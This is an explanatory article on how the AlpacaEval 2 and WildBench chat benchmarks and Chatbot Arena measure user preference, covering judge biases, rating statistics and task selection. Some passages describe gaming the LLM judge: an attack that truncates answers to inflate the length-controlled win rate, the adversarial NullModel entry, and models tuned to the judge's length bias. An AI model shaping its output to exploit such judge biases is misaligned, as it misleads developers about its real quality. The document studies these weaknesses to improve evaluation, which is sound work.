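# WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and how well they track real user preferences

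## Chat benchmarks, LLM judges and human votes

AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench are automated benchmarks for chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each benchmark tests every model under the same conditions on a fixed list of requests of the kind people type into a chatbot. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests and WildBench has 1,024. Another language model, called an LLM judge, is prompted to score each answer or to choose the better of two.

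Both benchmarks base their credibility on evidence that their scores correlate closely with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Whether a higher score also means better-served users depends on what exactly the judges and voters are doing.

### Requests without an answer key

The requests in AlpacaEval include "What is the capital of Australia?" and "How do I wrap a present neatly?", which *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites as an example of how easy the set is. A program can mark the first by looking for the word "Canberra". A good answer to the second might be six numbered steps, or three sentences and a tip about double-sided tape. Older automatic metrics count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they would give a lower score to whichever of these was less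 like the reference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that newer reference-based metrics also fall short, because nobody can collect references that cover all the valid answers.

Questions with an answer key miss much of what changes when a raw language model becomes an assistant. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues further trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, but its average grade from GPT-4 on 80 open-ended, two-part questions more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The model may have become far more useful in ways that MMLU doesn't measure, or it may mostly have learned a style. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as teaching the model "a style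 preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)".

Having people judge open-ended answers is expensive and slow. In *AlpacaFarm*, the project from which AlpacaEval grew, Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowd-workers a median of $21 an hour, and evaluating a single model on the 805 requests cost $242. That is too expensive for a team that tests a new version of its model every few days. PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, the documentation for the benchmark's software, lists $300 and a little over ten hours of work for 1,000 human comparisons, against $13.60 and 24 minutes for a GPT-4 judge. More careful human judgements take longer. Graduate students at Berkeley who fact-checked pairs of answers with a search engine spent three to five minutes on each pair.

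To test whether an LLM judge could stand in for people, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared them with GPT-4's verdicts on the same pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. This result made LLM judges respectable, but agreement varied widely, from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart in strength. A developer comparing this week's version of a model with last week's is at the low end of that range.

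### Grading one answer or choosing between two

A judge can grade the advice on wrapping a present in two ways. In single-answer grading, it gets the request and one answer, and gives the answer a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it gets the request and both answers (the six steps and the three sentences), and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Grading scales well because each new model needs only one verdict per request. But two answers that differ slightly may well get the same grade, and Zheng and colleagues warn that grades are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Comparison picks up smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Benchmarks avoid this by comparing every model only with fixed baselines. AlpacaEval 2 uses one baseline,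 and its main score is a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. WildBench uses both methods, with a grade called WB-Score and a comparison against three baselines called WB-Reward.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict, a problem that doesn't arise when answers are graded one at a time. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and showed GPT-4 the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and in 30% it favoured whichever answer came first. The problem persisted with a stronger model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tested the later GPT-4o on pairs of answers to AlpacaEval's requests, and the model's choice changed with the order in 58.3% of them, though many of those pairs were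 probably too close to call. The usual remedies are to randomise the order, which cancels the effect on average, or to ask in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 as a university research project, later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after seeing the names do not count towards the rankings.

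Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks voters to choose the better of two answers instead of grading them because nobody can make so many strangers use the same grading scale. By 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the main critique of its rankings.

To check the quality of the crowd's votes, Chiang and colleagues had two experts judge the answers from 160 battles with careful fact-checking. The crowd agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the models, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A separate concern is that they expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

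### From votes to ratings

To turn millions of separate votes into one list, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for exactly this kind of data. It gives every model $m$ a single strength $\xi_m$, and the probability that voters prefer model $A$ to model $B$ depends only on the difference in strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

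Two language models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Fitting the statistical model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Language models that were never compared directly can still be ranked through the opponents they share. If voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they prefer B to C by the same margin, the statistical model multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time.

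That prediction is an assumption about voters, and it can be wrong. People might prefer A to B for its code, and C to A for its jokes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the rule that each model has a single strength score on Arena votes, and reports that the rule fails for similar models.

The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry and got markedly more stable ratings, as it reported in the blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Chess ratings have to keep changing because players improve and decline. Most language models stay the same after release, as Arena explains, and the site has the full record of votes, so it can fit all the ratings to those votes at once.

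The published numbers still look like chess ratings, because Arena stretches the strengths and adds 1,000, a change it calls purely cosmetic. On the chess scale, with ratings $R$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Real leads at the top are much smaller. In the ratings for 16 to 22 November 2026, which IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 stood 22nd with 1488. The gap is 39 points. Then $10^{-39/400}$ is about 0.80, and 1/1.80 is about 0.56. Voters who saw the two side by side would be expected to choose the leader 56 times in 100, and the model in 22nd place 44 times. Twenty-one places on the leaderboard come down to six votes in a hundred away from a coin toss.

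The ratings are also estimates. In a worked example on a public set of votes, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* rates the second-placed model at 1098 (95% confidence interval 1082 to 1114) and the third at 1093 (1078 to 1108). The votes are not enough to establish which model is better. The ranking method of Chiang and colleagues therefore places one model below another only when their intervals do not overlap.

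### What it means for two rankings to agree

The developers of a benchmark compare its scores with Arena ratings by computing a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. The Pearson correlation asks how nearly the points fall on a straight line when one plots the scores $x$ against the ratings $y$:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation ignores the sizes and looks only at the order. It is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. With $n$ models, no ties, and $d$ for the difference between a model's two ranks, it simplifies to

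$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Take five invented models and two invented benchmarks:

| Model | Arena rating | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1300 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 1250 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 1200 | 25 | 30 |
| D | 1150 | 20 | 31 |
| E | 1100 | 15 | 20 |
| **Pearson** | | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| **Spearman** | | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Benchmark 1 has the order right, so its Spearman correlation is perfect, but it greatly exaggerates A's lead, which lowers its Pearson correlation. Benchmark 2 has the spacing nearly right but puts D slightly above C. Each of those two models is one rank out, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. Which benchmark tracks the Arena better therefore depends on the coefficient, and the two real benchmarks are presented with different ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues report Spearman for AlpacaEval 2, reasoning that the relationship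 between win rates and ratings is nonlinear. Lin and colleagues lead with Pearson for WildBench. Spearman is also coarse when there are few models, and in this toy example one swap between neighbours lowers it by 0.10.

A high correlation of either kind says little about single answers. The AlpacaEval documentation has a striking demonstration of this, a "judge" that always picks the longer answer without reading either. It matched the majority of human annotators on 62.2% of single comparisons. The best GPT-4 judge matched them on 69.2%, and one human annotator matched the majority of the others on only 65.7%. On single answers, then, the three are close together. When the same judges ranked whole models, GPT-4's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human one, and the length rule's had 0.27. (There were only nine models, so neither figure is precise.)

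The reason is that random errors average out over many requests, while errors that consistently favour certain models do not. Suppose a judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong purely at random. A model that people prefer 60% of the time will then score 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, and one that people prefer 40% of the time will score 46%. The scores are closer together, but with enough requests the models still rank in the right order. The length rule's errors always favour the same long-winded models, so adding requests doesn't cancel them out. A benchmark can therefore rank models well even if its judge is too unreliable to trust on a particular answer. It can also rank them badly with a judge that agrees reasonably well with people on single answers, if that judge's mistakes all favour the same kind of model.

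### Three things called "user preference"

Papers on these benchmarks use "human preference" or "user preference" for at least three different things. One is a judge's prediction. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues state that AlpacaEval's win rate is a prediction of what human annotators would choose, averaged over the requests. WildBench's scores are also a judge's predictions. Its requests come from the logs of real chatbot users, but those users never see the answers being scored. GPT-4-Turbo assigns the WB-Score, although its scale, which runs from very poor to perfect, may make it look like a measure of satisfaction.

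Chatbot Arena measures people's choices between two answers to their own requests. These votes reflect user preferences much more directly, but they are based on reading the answers rather than using them. Someone who asks how to wrap a present, for example, votes before trying the instructions.

The third is how satisfied people are with their own use of a system, as they report it or show it through their behaviour. None of the three scoring systems measures this, though Arena's founders have considered it. A conference poster by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues names "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric.

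Even on Arena, voters' satisfaction can change while their choices between models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a voter who presses "both are bad" if neither answer reaches a threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. It then analyzes 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet among 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please without changing which models they preferred. Bradley-Terry ratings cannot capture this change because the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model would leave its predictions the same.

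## AlpacaEval 2 and its length-controlled win rate

How closely an AlpacaEval 2 score tracks user preferences depends on where its 805 requests come from and how the benchmark turns the judge's verdicts into a percentage.

### Where the 805 instructions come from

In 2023 Stanford researchers put Alpaca, a small chat model, on the web as a public demo and recorded what visitors typed. The logs would have made a natural test set, but the demo's terms of use did not allow the researchers to publish them. Dubois, Li and colleagues therefore built a substitute from five test sets that were already public:

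| Source | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, a project in which a language model wrote training tasks | 252 | 31% |
| Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot | 188 | 23% |
| Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley | 156 | 19% |
| Anthropic's test set for helpfulness | 129 | 16% |
| Vicuna, a chatbot from the group behind Chatbot Arena | 80 | 10% |

The mixture includes "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression", a request to turn Martin Luther King's best-known speech into a rap hit, and a question about free tools that scan code for security flaws. AlpacaEval later adopted the set with small changes, mainly to the layout of the Self-Instruct tasks.

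To test the substitute, Dubois, Li and colleagues hand-picked 200 real instructions from the demo logs, leaving out personal information, toxic or unsafe content, and questions to the chatbot about itself. They then used the same simulated judges to compute win rates for eleven systems on both sets. The two sets of win rates agreed closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.97 (a Pearson correlation of about 0.98). This is the evidence behind Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues' statement that the instructions were "chosen to be representative of user interactions on the Alpaca web demo".

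The test shows that the public instructions and the demo instructions rank models in nearly the same way, but not that the two sets are similar in topic or difficulty. It was also fairly easy to pass, because the systems ranged from a raw LLaMA-7B, which won 11% of its comparisons, to GPT-4, which won 79%. With models that far apart, most sensible sets of requests would give similar win rates.

Lin and colleagues classify AlpacaEval as not coming from real users because experts or crowd-workers put its tasks together. They also find the tasks easy and repetitive. Their examples include a question about the capital of Australia, "Can you write code?" and more than twenty requests for recipes. Over half of the tasks ask for information, while 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. That 3% is about 24 of the 805 tasks, roughly the same as the number of recipe requests. The average request is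 165 characters long, compared with 979 in WildBench, and none includes earlier conversation.

Lin and colleagues were introducing a rival benchmark and chose their examples to make a point. The set also includes a nontrivial question about whether mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a way of describing sound, are the same as a mel spectrogram. But their description and the Stanford one are compatible. A set of borrowed requests can resemble the traffic of one demo and still be a poor sample of what people ask in general, especially since the demo's visitors were trying out a model with only 7 billion parameters. Dubois, Li and colleagues claim only that the set can serve as a proxy for "simple demo interactions". AlpacaEval's developers go further in the PyPI documentation, warning that the instructions might not represent real usage or the advanced applications of models like GPT-4, and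 that this probably makes the best closed models look closer to open ones than they are.

### From verdicts to a win rate

The first version of AlpacaEval compared every model with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The baseline soon became too weak. In the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. On 3 January 2024 the developers released AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo (the version OpenAI calls gpt-4-1106-preview) as both baseline and judge.

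To score a model, a developer has it answer all 805 requests. The software pairs each answer with the baseline's stored answer to the same request and puts the two in random order. It derives the order from the request, so the baseline's answer to each request appears in the same position for every model. The judge then picks the better answer with a single token, the unit of text a language model produces in one step.

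AlpacaEval 2 doesn't count that verdict as a plain win or loss. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible one, and the software reads off the probability for each of the two answers. If the judge puts 70% on the tested model's answer, the request contributes 0.7. If the two answers are identical, it contributes 0.5. With $f(z_m, z_b, x)$ for the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer $z_m$ to the baseline's answer $z_b$ on request $x$, the win rate is the average over all requests, in percent:

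$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

If three requests have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate is their average, 60%. Counting winners would give 67% and lose the difference between a narrow verdict and a clear one. The switch to single-token verdicts and probabilities also reduced the judge's preference for long answers, which the developers had not expected. A full run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

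The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by construction. A win rate of 30% means that the judge gives the tested model's answers, on average, a 30% chance of being preferred to the baseline's. A model can score 30% by being somewhat worse on every request, or by being clearly better on three requests in ten and clearly worse on the rest. The average doesn't distinguish between these two models, though they would serve their users very differently.

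The win rate also has a sampling error, because the 805 requests are a sample of what people might ask. The standard error peaks at about 1.8 points, for a model that wins half its comparisons outright. Two models that score 50% and 52% are therefore hard to tell apart, though a paired comparison on the same requests can distinguish them somewhat better than their separate errors suggest.

### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

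AlpacaEval's designers knew early on that the judge favoured long answers, but they didn't correct for this at first because their human annotators did too. When one answer was clearly longer, the annotators chose it 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge 68%. The designers changed their minds because of the public leaderboard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues report that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases more than they probably could have exploited human biases. Since 12 March 2024 the main score has been the length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

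The estimate comes from a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here it predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

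The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number $t$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and zero into one half. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same function for Arena ratings. If the formula had only the model term, it would be the Bradley-Terry formula.

**The model term** is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline, and it is the same for every request.

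**The length term** takes the difference in length between the two answers to a request and divides it by the standard deviation of those differences, so a value of 1 means the answer is unusually long by that model's own standards. The tanh function then flattens large values and keeps them from exceeding 1, reflecting the assumption that extra length matters less and less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge responds to length for this pair of models.

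**The instruction term** adjusts for the baseline being better at some requests than others. $\gamma_x$ describes how hard request $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ describes how strongly the tested model's results follow that pattern. The term makes the estimate more precise by accounting for differences between requests that have nothing to do with length.

The developers estimated the 805 values of $\gamma_x$ once, using all the models on the leaderboard at the time. They then fit only $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model, using that model's 805 verdicts, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

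To get the LC win rate, one sets the difference in length to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and the LC win rate is the average of what remains:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Take an invented request where the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1.0 and there is no instruction term. The tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the sum is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, and the regression predicts that the judge prefers the longer answer with a probability of 59%. Without the length term the sum is −0.4 and the probability is 40%. Other lengths give the following:

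| Length difference (standard deviations) | Length term | Predicted win rate | After length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.76 | 24% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| +1 | 0.76 | 59% | 40% |
| +2 | 0.96 | 64% | 40% |

The first extra standard deviation of length adds 19 points to the win rate and the second adds only 5, because tanh flattens out. The length correction turns the long answer's narrow win into a clear loss and raises the short answer's win rate by 16 points.

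The regression estimates the effect of length from how a model's results vary between its relatively long and relatively short answers, without changing the length of any answer or collecting new verdicts from the judge. This estimate can be wrong if the model's long answers are also better or worse for some other reason.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. They took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the others down to a few characters. The doctored answers deserved a very low score, and their raw win rate was 3.7%. But their LC win rate was 25.9%, because the regression fitted a pattern in which this "model" wins when its answers are as long as the baseline's and loses when they are short. To counter the attack, the developers add a small penalty on large values of $\phi$, which makes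 the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. With the penalty, the doctored answers' LC win rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times their raw win rate.

They also tried simpler corrections. One averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter answers. The same attack raised that score by 40.8 points, against 8.5 for the regression. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The attack raised this score by only 3.6 points, but the score no longer behaves like a win rate. The regression score still does, since the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40% against it.

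### What the correction changed

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tested how easily a developer could raise a score through length alone. They ran six models in three ways: as usual, with an instruction to answer in as much detail as possible, and with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The baseline's answers stayed the same throughout.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Standard: raw | Standard: LC | Verbose: raw | Verbose: LC |
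|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Across three prompts that differed by one sentence, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The model was the same each time, so a raw win rate can't measure the model alone. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across all the models, length control reduced the normalised standard deviation over the three prompts from 25% to 10%.

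The improvement is large for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral but not for every model. For the older GPT-4, the range shrinks only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Claude 2.1 normally trails the older GPT-4 by 5 points on the LC score, but when asked for detail it scores 30.3%, against 30.2% for GPT-4's standard answers. Some of the remaining range may be fair, because an instruction to be concise probably makes a model leave out things a reader would want, and a good benchmark should reflect that. The experiment can't separate this effect from bias that the regression missed.

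The correction also reordered the leaderboard. In these entries from March 2024, length is the average number of characters in an answer:

| Model | Length | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
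| Snorkel's Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |

By raw win rate, Snorkel's tuned version of a small open Mistral model was almost 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. After the length correction, it was more than 10 points behind. Closed models with short answers mostly rose. The models that fell the most were open ones whose developers had used preference optimisation, which trains a model to give the kind of answer that people or a judge model preferred in paired comparisons.

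Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues call this consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the benchmark's length bias. Ordinary preference training would produce the same pattern without any intent to exploit the benchmark. AlpacaFarm had already shown that such training makes answers longer, whether the feedback comes from people or from simulated judges. For instance, picking the best of 16 drafts with a model of annotators' preferences raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. A team that trained on such preferences could get a long-winded model and an inflated raw score without ever looking at AlpacaEval.

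### When users want the longer answer

The regression treats length as something that affects the judge's verdict without being part of an answer's quality. That is plainly right for padding, but length can also come from content, and an example from AlpacaFarm shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the model before preference training listed work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. After training, it gave a numbered list with a sentence or two on each, mentioning tight deadlines, debt and lack of sleep. The first answer suits someone filling in a quiz, but someone who has been sleeping badly and wonders why may get more from the second.

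The judge may prefer the second answer because it is more useful or only because it is longer. The regression can't distinguish these reasons because its only measure of an answer's form is the number of characters. If a model's strength is thoroughness, which takes space, some of that strength is counted in the length term and removed with it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues list this as a limitation, describing it as the "simplifying assumption" that one wants to compare the two models as if their answers had the same length.

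The assumption also has an odd consequence for terse models. The older GPT-4 wrote 1,140 characters on average, and its LC win rate of 30.2% estimates how it would do if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, which averaged 2,049. But its users received the short answers, to which the judge gave a raw win rate of 15.8%. If those answers scored low because they lacked useful detail, the raw rate describes the users' experience better. The common length is also arbitrary, since nobody chose GPT-4 Turbo's average as the length that suits readers.

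How much this matters depends on why people pick longer answers. The 64% figure for human annotators could reflect a real wish for detail, but AlpacaEval's developers suspect it has more to do with how they collected the judgements. They used 16 crowd-workers and believe these workers tended to favour length and lists over factual accuracy. Workers who are paid to compare answers to someone else's question have little reason to mind extra paragraphs or to check them.

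The main evidence for the length correction is from outside the annotation pool. The correction raised the benchmark's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports using it to correct the model rankings of early 2024, when long-winded open models ranked too high compared with Arena votes. It doesn't show how much a particular user values length. The correction is the same for everyone, but users who want an exhaustive briefing and users who want one line would be right to adjust it in opposite directions.

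### The leaderboard in late 2026

The public leaderboard has not been updated for almost two years and has no official entries for models from 2025 or 2026. The last change Ecosyste.ms recorded in the project's code repository was on 27 December 2024, and Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide to the benchmark, gives the same date for the last update of the scores.

The frozen leaderboard is topped by NullModel, an adversarial entry submitted to show that the benchmark can be gamed, with an LC win rate of 86.5%. Below it are community submissions, which outside developers ran themselves. One is a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2, tuned by preference optimisation, at 76.7%. Another combines answers from a Gemma model tuned with a method called SimPO, at 75.1%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of May 2024, had 57.5% in a July 2024 snapshot of the same leaderboard.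 The small Gemma probably scored higher because its tuning matched the judge's preferences, not because it served people far better than GPT-4o did.

AlpacaEval 2 can no longer score new models with its original judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, because OpenAI has shut that model down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives two different shutdown dates, 26 March and 23 October 2026, and both have passed. The model's 805 baseline answers are still available because AlpacaEval stores them as text, but a judge has to read each new model's answers. The *alpaca_eval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a general testing toolkit, still lists the retired model as the default judge, and EvalScope doesn't compute LC win rates. AlpacaEval's developers added GPT-4.1 as an alternative judge in August 2025, but according to OpenAI, that model will shut down on 14 January 2027.

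In an early test by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judged the same five models and ranked them in the same order. But Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude and 45.5% when it judged itself. Scores from a replacement judge therefore can't be compared with the old judge's scores, even if the ranking stays the same.

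AlpacaEval 2 may no longer separate today's models well because its baseline is old. GPT-4 Turbo's answers date from 2023, and strong newer models should beat most of them. An improvement that raises a model's win rate from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5. The same improvement would raise a 95% win rate only to 96.6%. Sampling error also shrinks near the top, but not by enough to make up for this. The developers replaced the earlier baseline, text-davinci-003, because of the same problem.

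In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the closest thing to a direct test, Ayyagari (2026) ran ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, on AlpacaEval 2 and two similar benchmarks. For AlpacaEval 2, he kept the 805 requests and GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers but used new judges and the raw win rate. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the whole evaluation ten times on identical inputs. Its verdicts on AlpacaEval 2 had a flip rate of 5.3% between runs, even though Ayyagari had switched off deliberate randomness.

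These flips mostly cancelled out. The same models made up the top three, the top five and so on in every run, and none moved from beating the baseline to losing to it. The exact order was much less certain. Among the ten ranked models, the data could not establish which was better in four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs. Ayyagari attributes this to the limited number of requests, not to inconsistent judging, so a perfectly consistent judge would leave the same uncertainty. AlpacaEval 2 could still separate strong models of that generation from weak ones, but about half of the individual ranks carried no information. The ten did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which are even further from a 2023 baseline.

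Researchers still use the benchmark for a narrower purpose, to compare versions of their own models. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) uses the 805 requests to test how far training can improve a small model relative to a larger one in the same family. Its protocol differs from the public leaderboard's, and the paper states that its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard or with other papers. It adds that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena applies only to the default judge and baseline.

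The same paper points out that the standard errors printed for LC win rates understate their uncertainty. The software printed at most 0.26 points for the LC win rates, compared with 1.76 for the raw win rate of one of the Llama models. The LC figure measures only how tightly the regression fits the verdicts it was given. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of the 805 requests, so a lead of one LC point can look decisive when it may be due to chance.

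## WildBench and its checklist-based scores

Lin and colleagues built WildBench to avoid two weaknesses they saw in AlpacaEval 2: easy requests that didn't come from real users, and a judge that picks a winner without giving reasons. WildBench takes its tasks from the logs of a working chatbot. Its judge must write an analysis, guided by a checklist for that task, before it grades an answer or chooses between two. The tasks are much closer to real use than AlpacaEval's, but in selecting them Lin and colleagues also filtered out a lot of what people ask.

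### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

WildBench's tasks come from WildChat, a project of the research institute Ai2 that collected one million conversations between users and a chatbot running on OpenAI's models. As Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) explain in *How People Use ChatGPT*, these users had agreed to share their conversations publicly for research. The data therefore leaves out people who would refuse to share, and those who agreed may have withheld their most private questions.

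Lin and colleagues first applied six filters:

| Filter | Rule | Whose requests it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Drop requests under 10 or over 3,000 tokens | People who ask brief questions or paste in long documents |
| Turns | Drop conversations with more than five turns | People who work through a problem at length |
| Language | Keep only English | Everyone who writes in another language |
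| Toxicity | Drop toxic conversations | People whose conversations count as toxic, whatever their purpose |
| Similarity | Drop requests that closely resemble another one | People with common needs |
| Repeat users | Keep only the last conversation from each device | Frequent users, for all but one conversation |

"How do I wrap a present neatly?" would fail the first filter, because it has only about eight tokens.

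The similarity filter uses a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Lin and colleagues compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, and discarded requests that scored above 0.9. This keeps WildBench from having a cluster of similar requests like AlpacaEval's twenty-odd recipe requests. But if a thousand people ask for the same kind of cover letter in nearly the same words, the filter keeps only one of their requests. Similarly, the device filter counts someone who uses the chatbot every day as much as someone who tried it once. This stops a few heavy users from dominating the benchmark, but it also gives little weight to the people who rely on chatbots most.

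Three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, then rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". Lin and colleagues dropped the tasks that all three models rated easy or very easy, because a request that every model answers well can't help to rank them. But people send easy requests all the time, and a model can handle them badly, for instance by burying a one-line answer under several headings. WildBench scores would barely reflect such failures.

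Lin and colleagues randomly sampled 1,500 of the harder tasks, with categories distributed much as in WildChat. GPT-4 Turbo summarised what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to remove nonsensical tasks. This left 1,024 tasks.

Lin and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as "natural". That is fair for the mix of categories, which they sampled to match WildChat's, but not for the requests within each category. If WildChat has many simple coding questions and a few hard ones, WildBench keeps coding's share of the total but fills it mostly with the hard ones.

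Many tasks also include part of the earlier conversation, up to four turns. The whole prompt averages 3,402 characters, about three and a half times the length of the final request alone. The earlier replies came from the original chatbot, so the tested model has to continue a conversation that another model began. This tests whether it can use context, which AlpacaEval's single requests can't do. It doesn't test how the conversation continues after the model's reply, when a real user might ask for a correction or give up.

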